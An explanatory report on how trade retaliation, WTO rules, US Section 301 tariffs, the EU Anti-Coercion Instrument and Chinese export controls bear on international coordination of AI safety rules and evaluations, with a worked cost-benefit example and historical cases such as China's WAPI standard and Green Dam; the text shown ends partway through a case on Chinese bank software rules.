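# Trade retaliation and international coordination on AI safety

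## What do trade rules have to do with AI safety?

Governments that want common safety rules for advanced AI also trade with one another, under agreements they wrote mostly in the early 1990s. Safety rules and trade conflict when one government sets a safety requirement for AI products and another sees it as a barrier to its exports. The exporting country can then complain under trade law. It can also use trade retaliation, which means imposing or threatening tariffs, export controls or other trade limits in response to another government's policy.

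In March 2022, China raised a complaint of this kind at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva body that administers most of the world's trade rules. It objected to the European Union's draft AI Act, which the EU had notified to other members a few months earlier. Under the draft, developers of "high-risk" AI systems would have to show, before selling them in Europe, that the systems met EU requirements on matters such as accuracy, security and human oversight. China objected even though European developers would face the same test as foreign ones.

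*Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) follows the exchange through the WTO's records. China thought the draft defined AI systems too broadly, and asked the EU to drop inspectors' power to see a system's source code. The EU answered that its definition built on the one used by the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and that inspectors would have to give reasons before asking for code. From November 2022 China also questioned the testing procedures and the size of the penalties. The EU replied that the procedures came from its existing product laws and that the fines were modelled on those in its data protection law.

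China got very little for its trouble, at least on paper. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, compares China's requests with the law the EU finally adopted. China began with eight points and later stopped asking for a new definition, and the final definition stayed broad. EU officials explained their draft to China without taking much from China into it. (Lachmann works from public minutes, and Azevedo points out that members settle many such matters in private, so a quiet concession could have escaped both of them.)

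All this took place in the committee that oversees the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), the WTO agreement on product rules, standards and testing procedures. Members must notify the committee of draft rules that depart from international standards and may significantly affect trade. Other members can then raise a "specific trade concern", a question or protest that does not go before a judge. Trade law affects product rules mostly through this committee. By late 2025, according to Lachmann, members had sent in over 61,000 notifications and raised 886 concerns, while only 11 disputes had ever ended in a ruling on the TBT Agreement.

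### The three blocs

Lachmann found 47 concerns in this committee about the digital side of products, and all but one involved China, the EU or the United States. Other members challenged Chinese measures 19 times, European measures 16 times and American measures three times. China brought 14 of the 16 challenges to European measures. The United States raised 25 of the concerns, more than any other member.

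This is probably partly because the three regulate AI so differently. *AI-Related Disciplines* (Li and Tanita, 2024) describes the American approach as market-driven, the European one as led by legislation and the Chinese one as a hybrid, with rules developing alongside the industry. The comparison is two years old, but the broad contrast is still useful. The US government has relied on voluntary arrangements with developers, and on export controls where it sees a security risk, so foreigners have fewer American product rules to complain about.

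The EU's AI Act covers nearly all AI and sorts systems by risk. It bans some, such as systems that manipulate people's behaviour, and requires an assessment before sale for high-risk ones. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and the rest face no new duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to simplify how it takes effect. China has no single law like this. Its regulators write binding rules for particular kinds of service, and since 2023 they have required a security assessment for public chatbots that could sway opinion.

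A developer who wants to sell in all three places therefore faces three sets of demands, and each bloc defines a safe model differently. Complaints also go both ways. The United States and its allies raised their concern about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times between 2017 and November 2025, largely in the same words each time. In June 2026, according to Third World Network, China was objecting to the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act.

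### What governments coordinate on today

The most developed part of AI safety coordination is shared evaluation. An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves unsafely. For example, testers might ask it for help with a cyberattack and score its response. Several governments have set up institutes to do this work, and a network of these institutes was formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

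The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", and the network's stated purpose is now the science of measurement.

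The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests. For the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same three public question sets. They recorded every choice they made, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, because these choices can change a score. The network described this as a test of the testers more than of the model. The second exercise looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

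The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. That work covered nine languages and used two models as agents and two others to judge them. The UK led a strand on cybersecurity. Again, the participants cared more about method than about the models' results.

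The United States did not take part in that third exercise, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later exercise. They also found that in all three, the institutes that led the exercise ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent test, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. They found none for Canada either, so national income does not explain the gap. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes with the most control over those judges were not the ones best placed to notice. A government that only supplies tasks or translations has to trust the lead institute for the rest, which is tolerable in a research exercise but would be much harder to accept if the result decided whether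 a product could be sold.

In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance document, for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute UK AISI, explains that the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, keep two evaluations comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Governments and businesses can choose whether to use the guidance.

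International coordination on AI safety is less developed beyond model evaluation. Incident warnings would work like the alerts health authorities send one another about an outbreak, with the first government to see a model fail dangerously telling the others. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but it does not create a channel for rival governments to warn each other.

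Binding agreements with verification are further off. Verification means checking that another party is keeping an AI agreement, for example through inspections or records of computing use. One binding AI treaty exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, and the EU, the UK and the United States were among its first ten signatories. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and relies on each party to report on itself. An agreement limiting how companies train the most dangerous models would need stronger checks than self-reporting, because a party could gain a great deal by cheating.

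China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, and a Chinese state newspaper's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported that an agreement on it was signed in July 2026. International AI institutions are therefore starting to split along bloc lines.

### One test, two markets

Trade officials have dealt with a more ordinary version of the evaluation problem for decades, and the vocabulary comes from them. For example, when a factory makes a phone charger in one country to sell in another, both governments want proof that it will not overheat.

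The laboratory test is a conformity assessment, which is testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a rule. If each country requires a test in its own laboratory, the factory has to pay for two tests and wait for both. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's test results or certificates. A laboratory near the factory checks the charger against both the domestic and foreign limits, and the foreign government accepts the certificate without changing its own rule.

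Equivalence goes further than mutual recognition, because governments have to trust each other's regulators as well as each other's laboratories. Suppose one country caps the temperature of a charger's casing at 70 degrees after an hour's use and another caps it at 75 degrees after three hours. Each might decide that the other's rule prevents burns just as well, and let in any charger that meets either. The TBT Agreement encourages both practices but doesn't require them. Members should be willing to negotiate mutual recognition when another member asks, and should give positive consideration to equivalence.

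The network's joint tests fall short of mutual recognition, because no developer received a certificate that opens a foreign market. Mutual recognition is also harder to apply to AI than to chargers. A charger stays the same after it is tested, but a developer can update an AI model a week later. Two competent laboratories can get different scores from the same model if they prompt it differently, which is why the pilot teams recorded their settings.

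### The WTO's basic promises

The WTO has 166 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Its members have made each other a few promises that are relevant to AI safety.

Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has committed to a maximum tariff on each product in a list. A government that raises a tariff above its own maximum to punish another country for its AI law breaks that commitment, unless an exception covers the increase or the WTO has authorised it.

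WTO members have also promised most-favoured-nation treatment, which means giving every member the best treatment they give any one country. Free trade agreements are the main permitted exception. If the EU required safety tests for Chinese models but waived them for similar American ones, China would have an obvious complaint. National treatment requires members to treat imports no worse than similar domestic products, so a test that applied to foreign models but not European ones would break this rule. The AI Act applies to everyone who sells in Europe, which is one reason China's objections concerned the definition, the source code and the procedures rather than open discrimination.

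Separate agreements apply these ideas to different kinds of trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade covers goods, and the TBT Agreement adds detail on product rules. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, but a member owes national treatment only in the sectors it has signed up for. AI fits badly into this scheme. A model inside a toy or a car is traded as part of a good, while a chatbot that someone in Lyon uses on a server in California looks like a service, and Azevedo notes that members have avoided settling the question. All three agreements contain security exceptions or make room for security aims, and governments increasingly rely on these for digital matters.

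### Appeals into the void

A WTO member that thinks another has broken a promise must first hold talks with it. If talks fail, it can ask for a panel, a small group of experts who hear the case and rule on it. The ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it or the loser appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members. If the loser still does not comply, it can face penalties, and an arbitrator sets their size. WTO members allowed the EU to impose such penalties on the United States in a dispute over olives, according to a WTO notice reposted by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (*WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*).

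The appeal stage no longer works. Appointments need consensus, and the United States has refused to agree to any for years. The body lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019; since then, in the words of the European Union's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026), the WTO "no longer guarantees access to a binding, two-tier" resolution of disputes. The American position, in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), is that the country's "fundamental concerns" with the system remain unaddressed. (USTR is the Office of the United States Trade Representative, which runs American trade policy.)

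A WTO panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that, at a meeting on 24 February 2026, the United States blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time and appealed a ruling that China had won against American clean-energy tax credits. Law360 has since reported the 100th block in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

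Few people expect a quick repair of the WTO's dispute settlement system. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) write in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* that the Appellate Body will stay out of action for years. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (October 2026) gave a gloomy account of the wider reform talks.

Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), whose participants agree in advance to send appeals to arbitrators and accept the outcome. WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* reports that 16 members set it up in 2020. By October 2025 it had 58 members with 59.5% of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). A few more have joined since.

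The arrangement covers only disputes between its members. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists the EU, China, Japan and the UK among the participants, but not the United States. So if China challenged the EU's AI Act before a panel, the case could end in a binding ruling. A case between the United States and the EU could end that way only if the loser chose to let the ruling stand. Of the three, only the EU belongs to both the evaluation network and the working appeals system. The United States belongs only to the network, and China only to the appeals system.

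### Threats and law

How a trade threat affects a government is a separate question from what trade law permits. A government may have the legal right to demand a safety test and still drop it because a tariff on its cars would cost more than the test is worth. The tariff may be plainly illegal and still stay in place for years. China's complaint about the AI Act stayed within the legal channel and had little visible effect.

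The United States often applies pressure without going through the WTO. USTR publishes a yearly list of foreign trade barriers, and the 2026 edition includes South Korea's rules on AI procurement and security certification, according to *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). USTR doesn't need a WTO ruling to list a barrier. It also doesn't need one to open an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets it penalise foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

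The United States put extra duties on Brazilian goods after two Section 301 investigations, and on 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel to review them, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil belongs to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), an alternative way to hear appeals, but the United States does not. If Brazil wins, the United States can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. It made such an appeal in a dispute with China in February.

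## How does a trade threat change what a government decides?

A government deciding whether to keep a safety rule under threat of tariffs has to estimate how likely the tariffs are and how much they would cost. Both estimates depend on the legal powers behind the threat. Until February 2026, the US president claimed the power to raise tariffs immediately. Since then he has had to rely mostly on Section 301, which requires an investigation first.

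### Section 301, step by step

Section 301 gives its powers to the US Trade Representative (USTR), though the president can direct how USTR uses them. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), describes the procedure. USTR starts a case by opening an investigation, either on its own initiative or after a company petitions for one. It has 45 days to accept or refuse a petition. When it opens an investigation, it publishes a notice, takes public comments and asks the foreign government for talks.

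USTR then normally has 12 months to make a determination, a formal finding on whether the foreign practice justifies a response. If the practice breaks a trade agreement, or is "unjustifiable" and burdens American commerce, USTR has to act. If the practice is only "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, USTR can choose whether to act.

A complaint about a foreign AI law would probably take Section 301's optional route, because the term "unreasonable" is so broad. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs* (2026) explains that a practice can be unreasonable without breaching any American right under international law, as long as it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable". A safety test that complied with every WTO agreement could still count as unreasonable.

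After an adverse finding, USTR proposes a response, usually a tariff, and takes comments on that too. Once it decides to act, it has 30 days to do so, according to Kelley Drye's *What You Need to Know About USTR's New Section 301 Forced Labor* (2026), and can delay for up to 180 more. The law sets no maximum tariff rate. The tariff lapses after four years unless an industry that benefits from it asks to extend it.

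The whole process can take less than five months. On 12 March 2026, USTR opened cases against 60 economies for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. According to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), it reached its determination 82 days later. Tariffs of 10% to 12.5% took effect on 24 July, hours after USTR finalised them.

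Retaliating can bring on more tariffs. When China answered the first American tariffs in 2018 with its own, USTR extended its tariffs to more Chinese goods by modifying its existing action. Importers sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the extension in September 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026. So a country that retaliates against a Section 301 tariff can't count on USTR having to open a new case before it extends the tariffs.

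### How Section 301 replaced the emergency tariffs

In 2025 President Trump imposed his broadest tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign emergencies that requires no hearing, so he could raise them quickly. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) recounts that he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% less than a week after imposing it, and to 125% the next day. Together with an earlier tariff, this came to 145% on most Chinese goods.

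The same ruling ended the practice on 20 February 2026, when six of the nine justices held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency doesn't include a power to tax them. Other laws authorise tariffs, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes five. Trump immediately used one of them, Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows a temporary tariff for up to 150 days, to put a 10% tariff on imports from around the world from 24 February. In May the US Court of International Trade ruled 2–1 that this tariff also exceeded his authority (Almazora, 2026, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*). It expired in July anyway, and the forced-labour tariffs took its place.

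American tariff threats are now slower than they were in 2025, but the tariffs behind them may last longer because Section 301 explicitly mentions tariffs, unlike the emergency law. The remaining legal doubts are mostly about scale. The 60 economies in the forced-labour cases supply over 99% of American imports, so challengers can argue that Congress never meant a law about particular foreign practices to support a near-universal tariff. A tariff aimed at one country's AI law would avoid that objection because it would target one government over one identifiable act, as USTR's cases have for decades. Trump threatened something similar in July 2026 over an EU fine on Google.

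### The November determinations

USTR (2026) used the procedure again on 25 November. It determined that 14 economies had "unreasonable" practices that sustain excess manufacturing capacity, meaning that government support leads factories to produce more than buyers want. The tariff rates it proposed were higher than in the forced-labour cases (Newsroom America, *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies*, 2026).

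| Economy | Proposed ceiling | Ceiling with a trade deal |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% |
| India | 25% | 17% |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% |
| China | 20% | Truce already sets 20% |
| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | No lower rate offered |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15% | Framework deals already in place |

USTR also investigated Mexico and Norway but has made no finding on either. The ceilings take account of the forced-labour tariffs, so most countries would not pay both in full. China would pay its 20% on top of the roughly 25% tariffs from Trump's first term. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 20% could rise to 40% if talks break down or China fails to keep its commitments. The truce that sets the 20% ceiling expires on 10 January 2027.

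None of the tariffs are in force. Comments close on 5 January and hearings open on 25 January, so the tariffs may not start until February or March, according to 冯 (2026), in *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*. The same article reports that Singapore's trade ministry objected, pointing out that the United States has a trade surplus with Singapore.

The right-hand column of the table is more useful than the middle one for thinking about threats. Vietnam can cut its rate by 15 points by signing an agreement, which can cover any subject the negotiators choose. A finding that a country has too many factories therefore gives USTR leverage over unrelated subjects. The EU's position is less encouraging for governments considering concessions, because the EU already has a deal and still faces a 15% rate.

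### Europe's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), defines economic coercion as a foreign government applying or threatening a trade or investment measure to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop "a particular act". A threat of tariffs unless the EU softens the AI Act would fit that definition well. Officials also have to consider whether the foreign government has a legitimate concern that other countries recognise, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

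The European Commission, the EU's executive, first examines the threat, normally for no more than four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member states' governments vote, to confirm the finding by a qualified majority. The Council should take no more than about ten weeks. The Commission then seeks talks with the foreign government, and if those fail within a reasonable period it can adopt countermeasures. These include tariffs, import quotas, and restrictions on services, investment, public contracts and intellectual property. Such restrictions would matter more to an American software company than a tariff on steel.

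The process lasts about 15 months if each normal time limit is used in full, including six months to see whether talks are working and three months' notice before the measures apply. The regulation allows faster action in urgent cases. USTR took four and a half months from opening the forced-labour cases to collecting the money.

Getting enough votes may be a bigger problem than time. A finding of coercion needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (November 2026) collected 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The most widespread episode directly exposed seven states, and 12 states don't appear in the data. A state unaffected by a threat has little reason to vote for a finding that might start a trade war, even though the finding itself imposes no costs.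 The Observatory proposes letting the Commission make the finding alone while governments keep control of the response.

Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) similarly argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that Europe has the tool it needs to deal with coercion but lacks the political will to use it. Schaupp also wrote the Observatory's paper, so these are not independent opinions. Some member states want a further instrument modelled on Section 301. China's commerce ministry has promised to respond firmly to any discriminatory restrictions, according to China Daily's *EU gets rebuke for trade curb proposals* (2026).

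### China's export controls

China retaliates with tariffs too, but its strongest threat is to withhold supplies. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in electric motors, electronics and weapons. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. It announced much broader controls that October, then suspended them as part of the truce.

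A licence requirement has some advantages as a threat. Officials can slow approvals without announcing anything, then speed them up when talks go well. The foreign buyer may have no other supplier, whereas an exporter facing a tariff can at least pay it. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the White House said that China would address American concerns about rare-earth shortages. The Chinese ministry said only that it was reviewing applications that met its rules, according to *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026).

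China also uses legal procedures that resemble the American ones. It responded to the two large Section 301 cases of March 2026 by opening its own trade investigations. It then accepted that the United States could restore the tariffs the Supreme Court had struck down, provided the total went no higher than the two presidents had agreed in October 2025. This is some evidence that a credible counter-threat limits how high tariffs go, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent them.

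### When retaliation is lawful

WTO law permits retaliation mainly at the end of a case, as with the EU's penalties in the olives dispute. If the loser hasn't complied, the winner asks WTO members for authority to suspend trade commitments it made to the loser.

Article 23 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules requires a member that wants redress for a breach to use the WTO's procedures. The member may not decide for itself that another member has broken the rules, or retaliate without authorisation.

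The EU used Article 23 to challenge Section 301 itself, in a dispute numbered DS152. In its December 1999 report, the panel found that the statute, read alone, left USTR free to declare a breach before the WTO had ruled, which would violate Article 23. But the American government had committed itself, in a formal statement that Congress approved, to wait for WTO rulings, and it repeated this commitment to the panel. The panel accepted the commitment and let the law stand, but warned that its conclusion would no longer hold if the United States abandoned the commitment.

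The commitment covers only findings that a country has broken WTO rules. In its recent determinations, USTR has instead called foreign practices "unreasonable", a term that also covers lawful conduct. Article 23 arguably doesn't apply to those determinations.

The tariffs themselves are harder to defend. In WTO dispute DS543, China challenged tariffs that the United States imposed after its 2017 investigation into Chinese technology practices. The panel ruled in September 2020 that the tariffs broke most-favoured-nation treatment, since they applied only to China, and that they exceeded the maximum rates the United States had promised. The United States argued that it was protecting public morals against the theft of technology, but the panel found that it had not adequately explained how taxing the products it chose served that purpose. A tariff on one country's goods in response to its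 AI law would probably fail in the same way.

The United States appealed in October 2020 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case, and the tariffs are still in place. China did the same after a panel ruled in 2023 against the duties it had imposed in answer to American steel and aluminium tariffs. Its commerce ministry now calls the November proposals a serious breach of WTO rules. That is probably right, but breaking those rules rarely does a large economy much harm.

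The EU has tried to create a legal basis for retaliating without WTO authorization. Since 2021, its law has allowed retaliation when the EU wins before a WTO panel and the other side blocks the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument doesn't require a WTO case. It lets the EU suspend its own international obligations in response to coercion that violates international law. Whether Article 23 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding permits this is disputed, and no panel has had to decide it.

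### A worked example

Suppose a country exports 500 billion dollars of goods a year to a large trading partner. (All numbers here are invented.) The country plans a safety rule for advanced AI that the partner's companies would have to follow, and the partner threatens to raise tariffs on all those goods by 10 percentage points.

Suppose also that exporters absorb half the tariff by cutting prices and still sell as much as before. They lose 5% of 500 billion, or 25 billion. If the government thinks the tariff is 40% likely, the expected loss is 10 billion.

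The rule would be worth 60 billion to the world because it makes a serious accident less likely. The country itself gets 15% of that, or 9 billion. This is less than the expected loss of 10 billion if it keeps the rule, so a government that counts only its own gains and losses drops it.

Now suppose that several countries have agreed to retaliate together if the partner carries out its threat, and that this halves the chance of the tariff to 20%. The expected loss falls to 5 billion and the rule survives. In general, a government keeps the rule when

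*share of the benefit × total benefit > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation*.

With these figures the rule survives any chance of retaliation below 36%, which is 9 divided by 25.

The outcome depends mostly on the country's share of the benefit. A requirement that chatbots in local schools meet local teaching standards might be worth only 12 billion, all of it to the country's own people. Under the same 40% threat, the government keeps this rule because 12 is more than 10. The threat therefore removes a rule worth 60 billion but not one worth 12 billion. Rules against the worst AI accidents tend to resemble the 60 billion rule, since a test that stops a model from helping someone make a dangerous virus also protects people in countries that never paid for it. Small countries have the most trouble keeping such rules, because they get a smaller share of any worldwide benefit.

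That conclusion has a weakness, because some rules are more likely than others to provoke a threat. A safety test that uses a few weeks of a foreign developer's staff time may never provoke a tariff, while a rule that takes a share of the developer's revenue very likely will. If the rules with the most widely shared benefits are also cheap for foreign companies, they may not provoke threats.

The assumption that exporters absorb half the tariff also looks too high. Almazora cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that about 90% of the burden of the 2025 tariffs fell inside the United States. If exporters absorb only a tenth, the loss in the example shrinks from 25 billion to 5 billion, and the government should keep its rule even if the tariff is certain.

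But if exporters hold their prices, volumes can't stay fixed, because American buyers pay about 9% more and buy less. Suppose sales fall by 18%, or 90 billion, and the exporting country loses 15 cents on each dollar of lost sales because its workers and factories move to less productive uses. That adds 13.5 billion, bringing the total cost to roughly 17.6 billion. A 40% chance of that loss has an expected cost of about 7 billion, so the government still keeps the rule, but by a small margin. The decision depends on numbers that a trade ministry would struggle to estimate in advance.

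The model also assumes that the tariff goes away if the government gives in, which may not be true. If the chance of a tariff is 40% with the rule and 25% without it, the rule adds only 15 percentage points of risk, at an expected cost of 3.75 billion, and the government should keep it. In December 2026, US trading partners have reason to doubt that giving in would spare them, since five economies with framework deals still face proposed tariffs of 15%. A country that expects a tariff whatever it does has less to gain from giving in, so a threat works best when the government making it is known to keep its bargains.

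The arithmetic can also understate the political pressure against the rule, because it treats the 25 billion as a single sum. 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*, quotes a trade specialist, Yan Guangpu, who observes that Section 301 retaliation typically hits export industries unconnected to the original dispute. Carmakers and wine growers then lobby against an AI law that doesn't otherwise affect them, while most of the people the law would protect don't know that it would.

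Giving way may invite another threat, and a calculation that covers only one round leaves out this reason to stand firm. Governments can also partly give way by delaying or narrowing a rule. In practice, nobody knows the 60 billion figure. The tariff is published as a number in an official notice, but the benefit of an accident that didn't happen never is, so I expect ministers to give that benefit too little weight.

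### How often do threats work?

The best-known count of Section 301 cases is in Bayard and Elliott's *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (1994). They examined 72 cases from the law's first two decades and judged that the United States at least partly achieved its aims in 35, or 49%. Threats worked better against countries that sold a large share of their exports to the United States. This fits the example above, where the cost of refusing depends on the size of the exports at risk.

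Studies of economic sanctions in general report lower success rates. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott (1990), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, counted 40 successes among 115 episodes, or 35%. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined those 40 and accepted only five, or 4% of all the episodes, mostly because he thought that military force had decided the outcome or that the target had never really conceded. Because the two counts differ so much, anyone quoting a single rate should say who judged the cases.

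These collections consist largely of sanctions that governments imposed, which biases them. Suppose a powerful country makes 100 threats, and 50 targets give in at once. Of the 50 that refuse, it carries out the threat against 30 and drops it against the other 20. Six of the 30 give in later. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions finds 6 successes in 30, or 20%, while one who counts every threat finds 56 in 100. Imposed sanctions succeed less often because the targets most willing to concede gave in before any were imposed.

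In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) made this argument formally, tested it on American data, and found that targets conceded more when a dispute ended at the threat than when sanctions followed. Later researchers built a larger dataset that included threats from the start. Its current version, which Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi described in 2014, covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which a government threatened or imposed sanctions. Many of these cases were ordinary trade disputes.

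Bayard and Elliott's 49% success rate could be too high. Counting threats doesn't remove selection bias, because governments choose which threats to make, and USTR can pick cases it expects to win. A target may also "concede" something it had already planned to do, or promise a change and then not make it.

The estimate could also be too low. Suppose that, besides the 100 governments in the invented example, another 40 had abandoned a rule because they saw a threat coming. The true count would be 96 out of 140, or 69%, but neither researcher would have any record of those 40. This matters a great deal for AI safety because many of the rules in question don't exist yet. If a ministry leaves a testing requirement out of its first draft after a worried call from the trade department, there is no determination to count.

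## When have trade threats changed technology rules, and when have they failed?

Counts of trade threats show how often governments give way, but not why. Individual disputes can be more useful because ministers, companies and journalists often leave a record of who wanted what. In eight well-known cases since the 1980s, one government threatened trade retaliation over another's rule on technology, food or digital business. The threatened governments dropped, delayed or narrowed five of the rules and kept three, one of them with an added exception.

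### China's wireless encryption standard

China issued two standards for wireless networking equipment in May 2003, according to *WAPI* (Rollins, 2004), an industry lobbyist's timeline, and planned to make them compulsory that December. They required a Chinese security protocol, WAPI, in place of the one in Wi-Fi, the international standard. China had some reason to worry about Wi-Fi's security, since researchers had shown in 2001 how to break the encryption in early Wi-Fi equipment. But anyone could get the Wi-Fi specification free, while a foreign company that wanted WAPI had to negotiate with one of about two dozen Chinese firms, many of them potential competitors. It was also unclear whether WAPI was any more secure, according to Cromer's *China's WAPI Policy*.

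In March 2004 three members of the American cabinet wrote to a Chinese vice premier that China's Wi-Fi rule appeared inconsistent with its WTO commitments. They didn't threaten a tariff, but a lawsuit was credible because the United States brought the first WTO case against China that same month, over a tax on semiconductors. Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China by May, and Broadcom also decided to stop selling them there. The United States was buying about a fifth of China's exports, but the more immediate risk for China was losing the chips.

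China gave way in April. According to USTR, it agreed to suspend the WAPI requirement indefinitely, revise the standard and work with international standards bodies. Members of the International Organization for Standardization later rejected WAPI in favour of a Wi-Fi security standard. FierceWireless' *China's wireless encryption standard rejected* reported that China would still go ahead with WAPI at home.

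The requirement came back in 2009, this time for mobile phones. Chinese regulators had never approved phones that could use wireless networks, so foreign makers had to disable the feature. The regulators now agreed to approve such phones, but only if they supported WAPI as well as Wi-Fi. Chinese officials told the Americans that no written measure contained this condition, according to the US complaint in the WTO document *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009). An unwritten rule is harder to challenge than a published one, so foreign companies may have ended up with a worse problem than before.

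American pressure probably mattered in 2004, but it wasn't the only cause. China had already postponed the rule in November 2003, after talks with industry and months before the cabinet letter. Its legal position was also weak. The TBT Agreement requires members to base their product rules on international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Cromer adds that even if China needed WAPI, the government could have licensed it directly to every manufacturer instead of sending foreign firms to their competitors.

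### Green Dam

In May 2009 China's industry ministry ordered that every computer sold in the country from 1 July come with Green Dam, a Chinese web-filtering program. The ministry said it wanted to protect children from pornography. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China reported that outside tests found the program also blocked political and religious material, including references to the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

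On 24 June, in a letter summarised by USTR (2009), the US commerce secretary and trade representative asked China to revoke the order. They questioned whether China had met its duty to notify the WTO, listed complaints about the software's stability and security, and offered talks on better ways to promote parental controls. Again they didn't mention tariffs. The main things at stake were sales of foreign computers in China and China's reputation as a place to do business.

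The ministry postponed the order on 30 June, a few hours before it was due to take effect. CECC's *Chinese Government Delays Pre-Installation of Censorship Software on Computers Sold in China* reports that the ministry's spokesman said companies had complained of a heavy workload and too little time. Schools and internet cafes would still get the software. In August the minister confirmed that private buyers wouldn't have to install it.

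This case is the weakest evidence of the eight that trade threats work, because nearly everyone disliked Green Dam. Chinese internet users mocked it, and researchers at the University of Michigan found within days that a malicious website could use it to take over a computer. USTR's *Keeping Markets Open* lists the case among the agency's successes but also credits industry groups and other governments. But Acer had agreed to install the program and some Lenovo computers already carried it, so the ministry could probably have enforced the order if it had been determined to.

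### The bank software rules

In December 2014, China's bank regulator issued guidelines requiring 75% of the information technology in Chinese banks to be "secure and controllable" by 2019. In practice this meant products that were developed in China or whose makers had shown their source code to Chinese inspectors. Edward Snowden had recently disclosed that American spies planted code in exported equipment, so the security motive was real. The guidelines would also have pushed IBM and Oracle out of a large market.

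The United States asked China at the WTO to clarify the rules and worked with Europe and Japan on a joint response. President Obama came closer to an open threat in March 2015, when he said China would have to change a draft counter-terrorism law with similar demands if it wanted to do business with the United States. China stood to lose more than exports, because it was negotiating an investment treaty with the United States and President Xi was due to make a state visit there in September.

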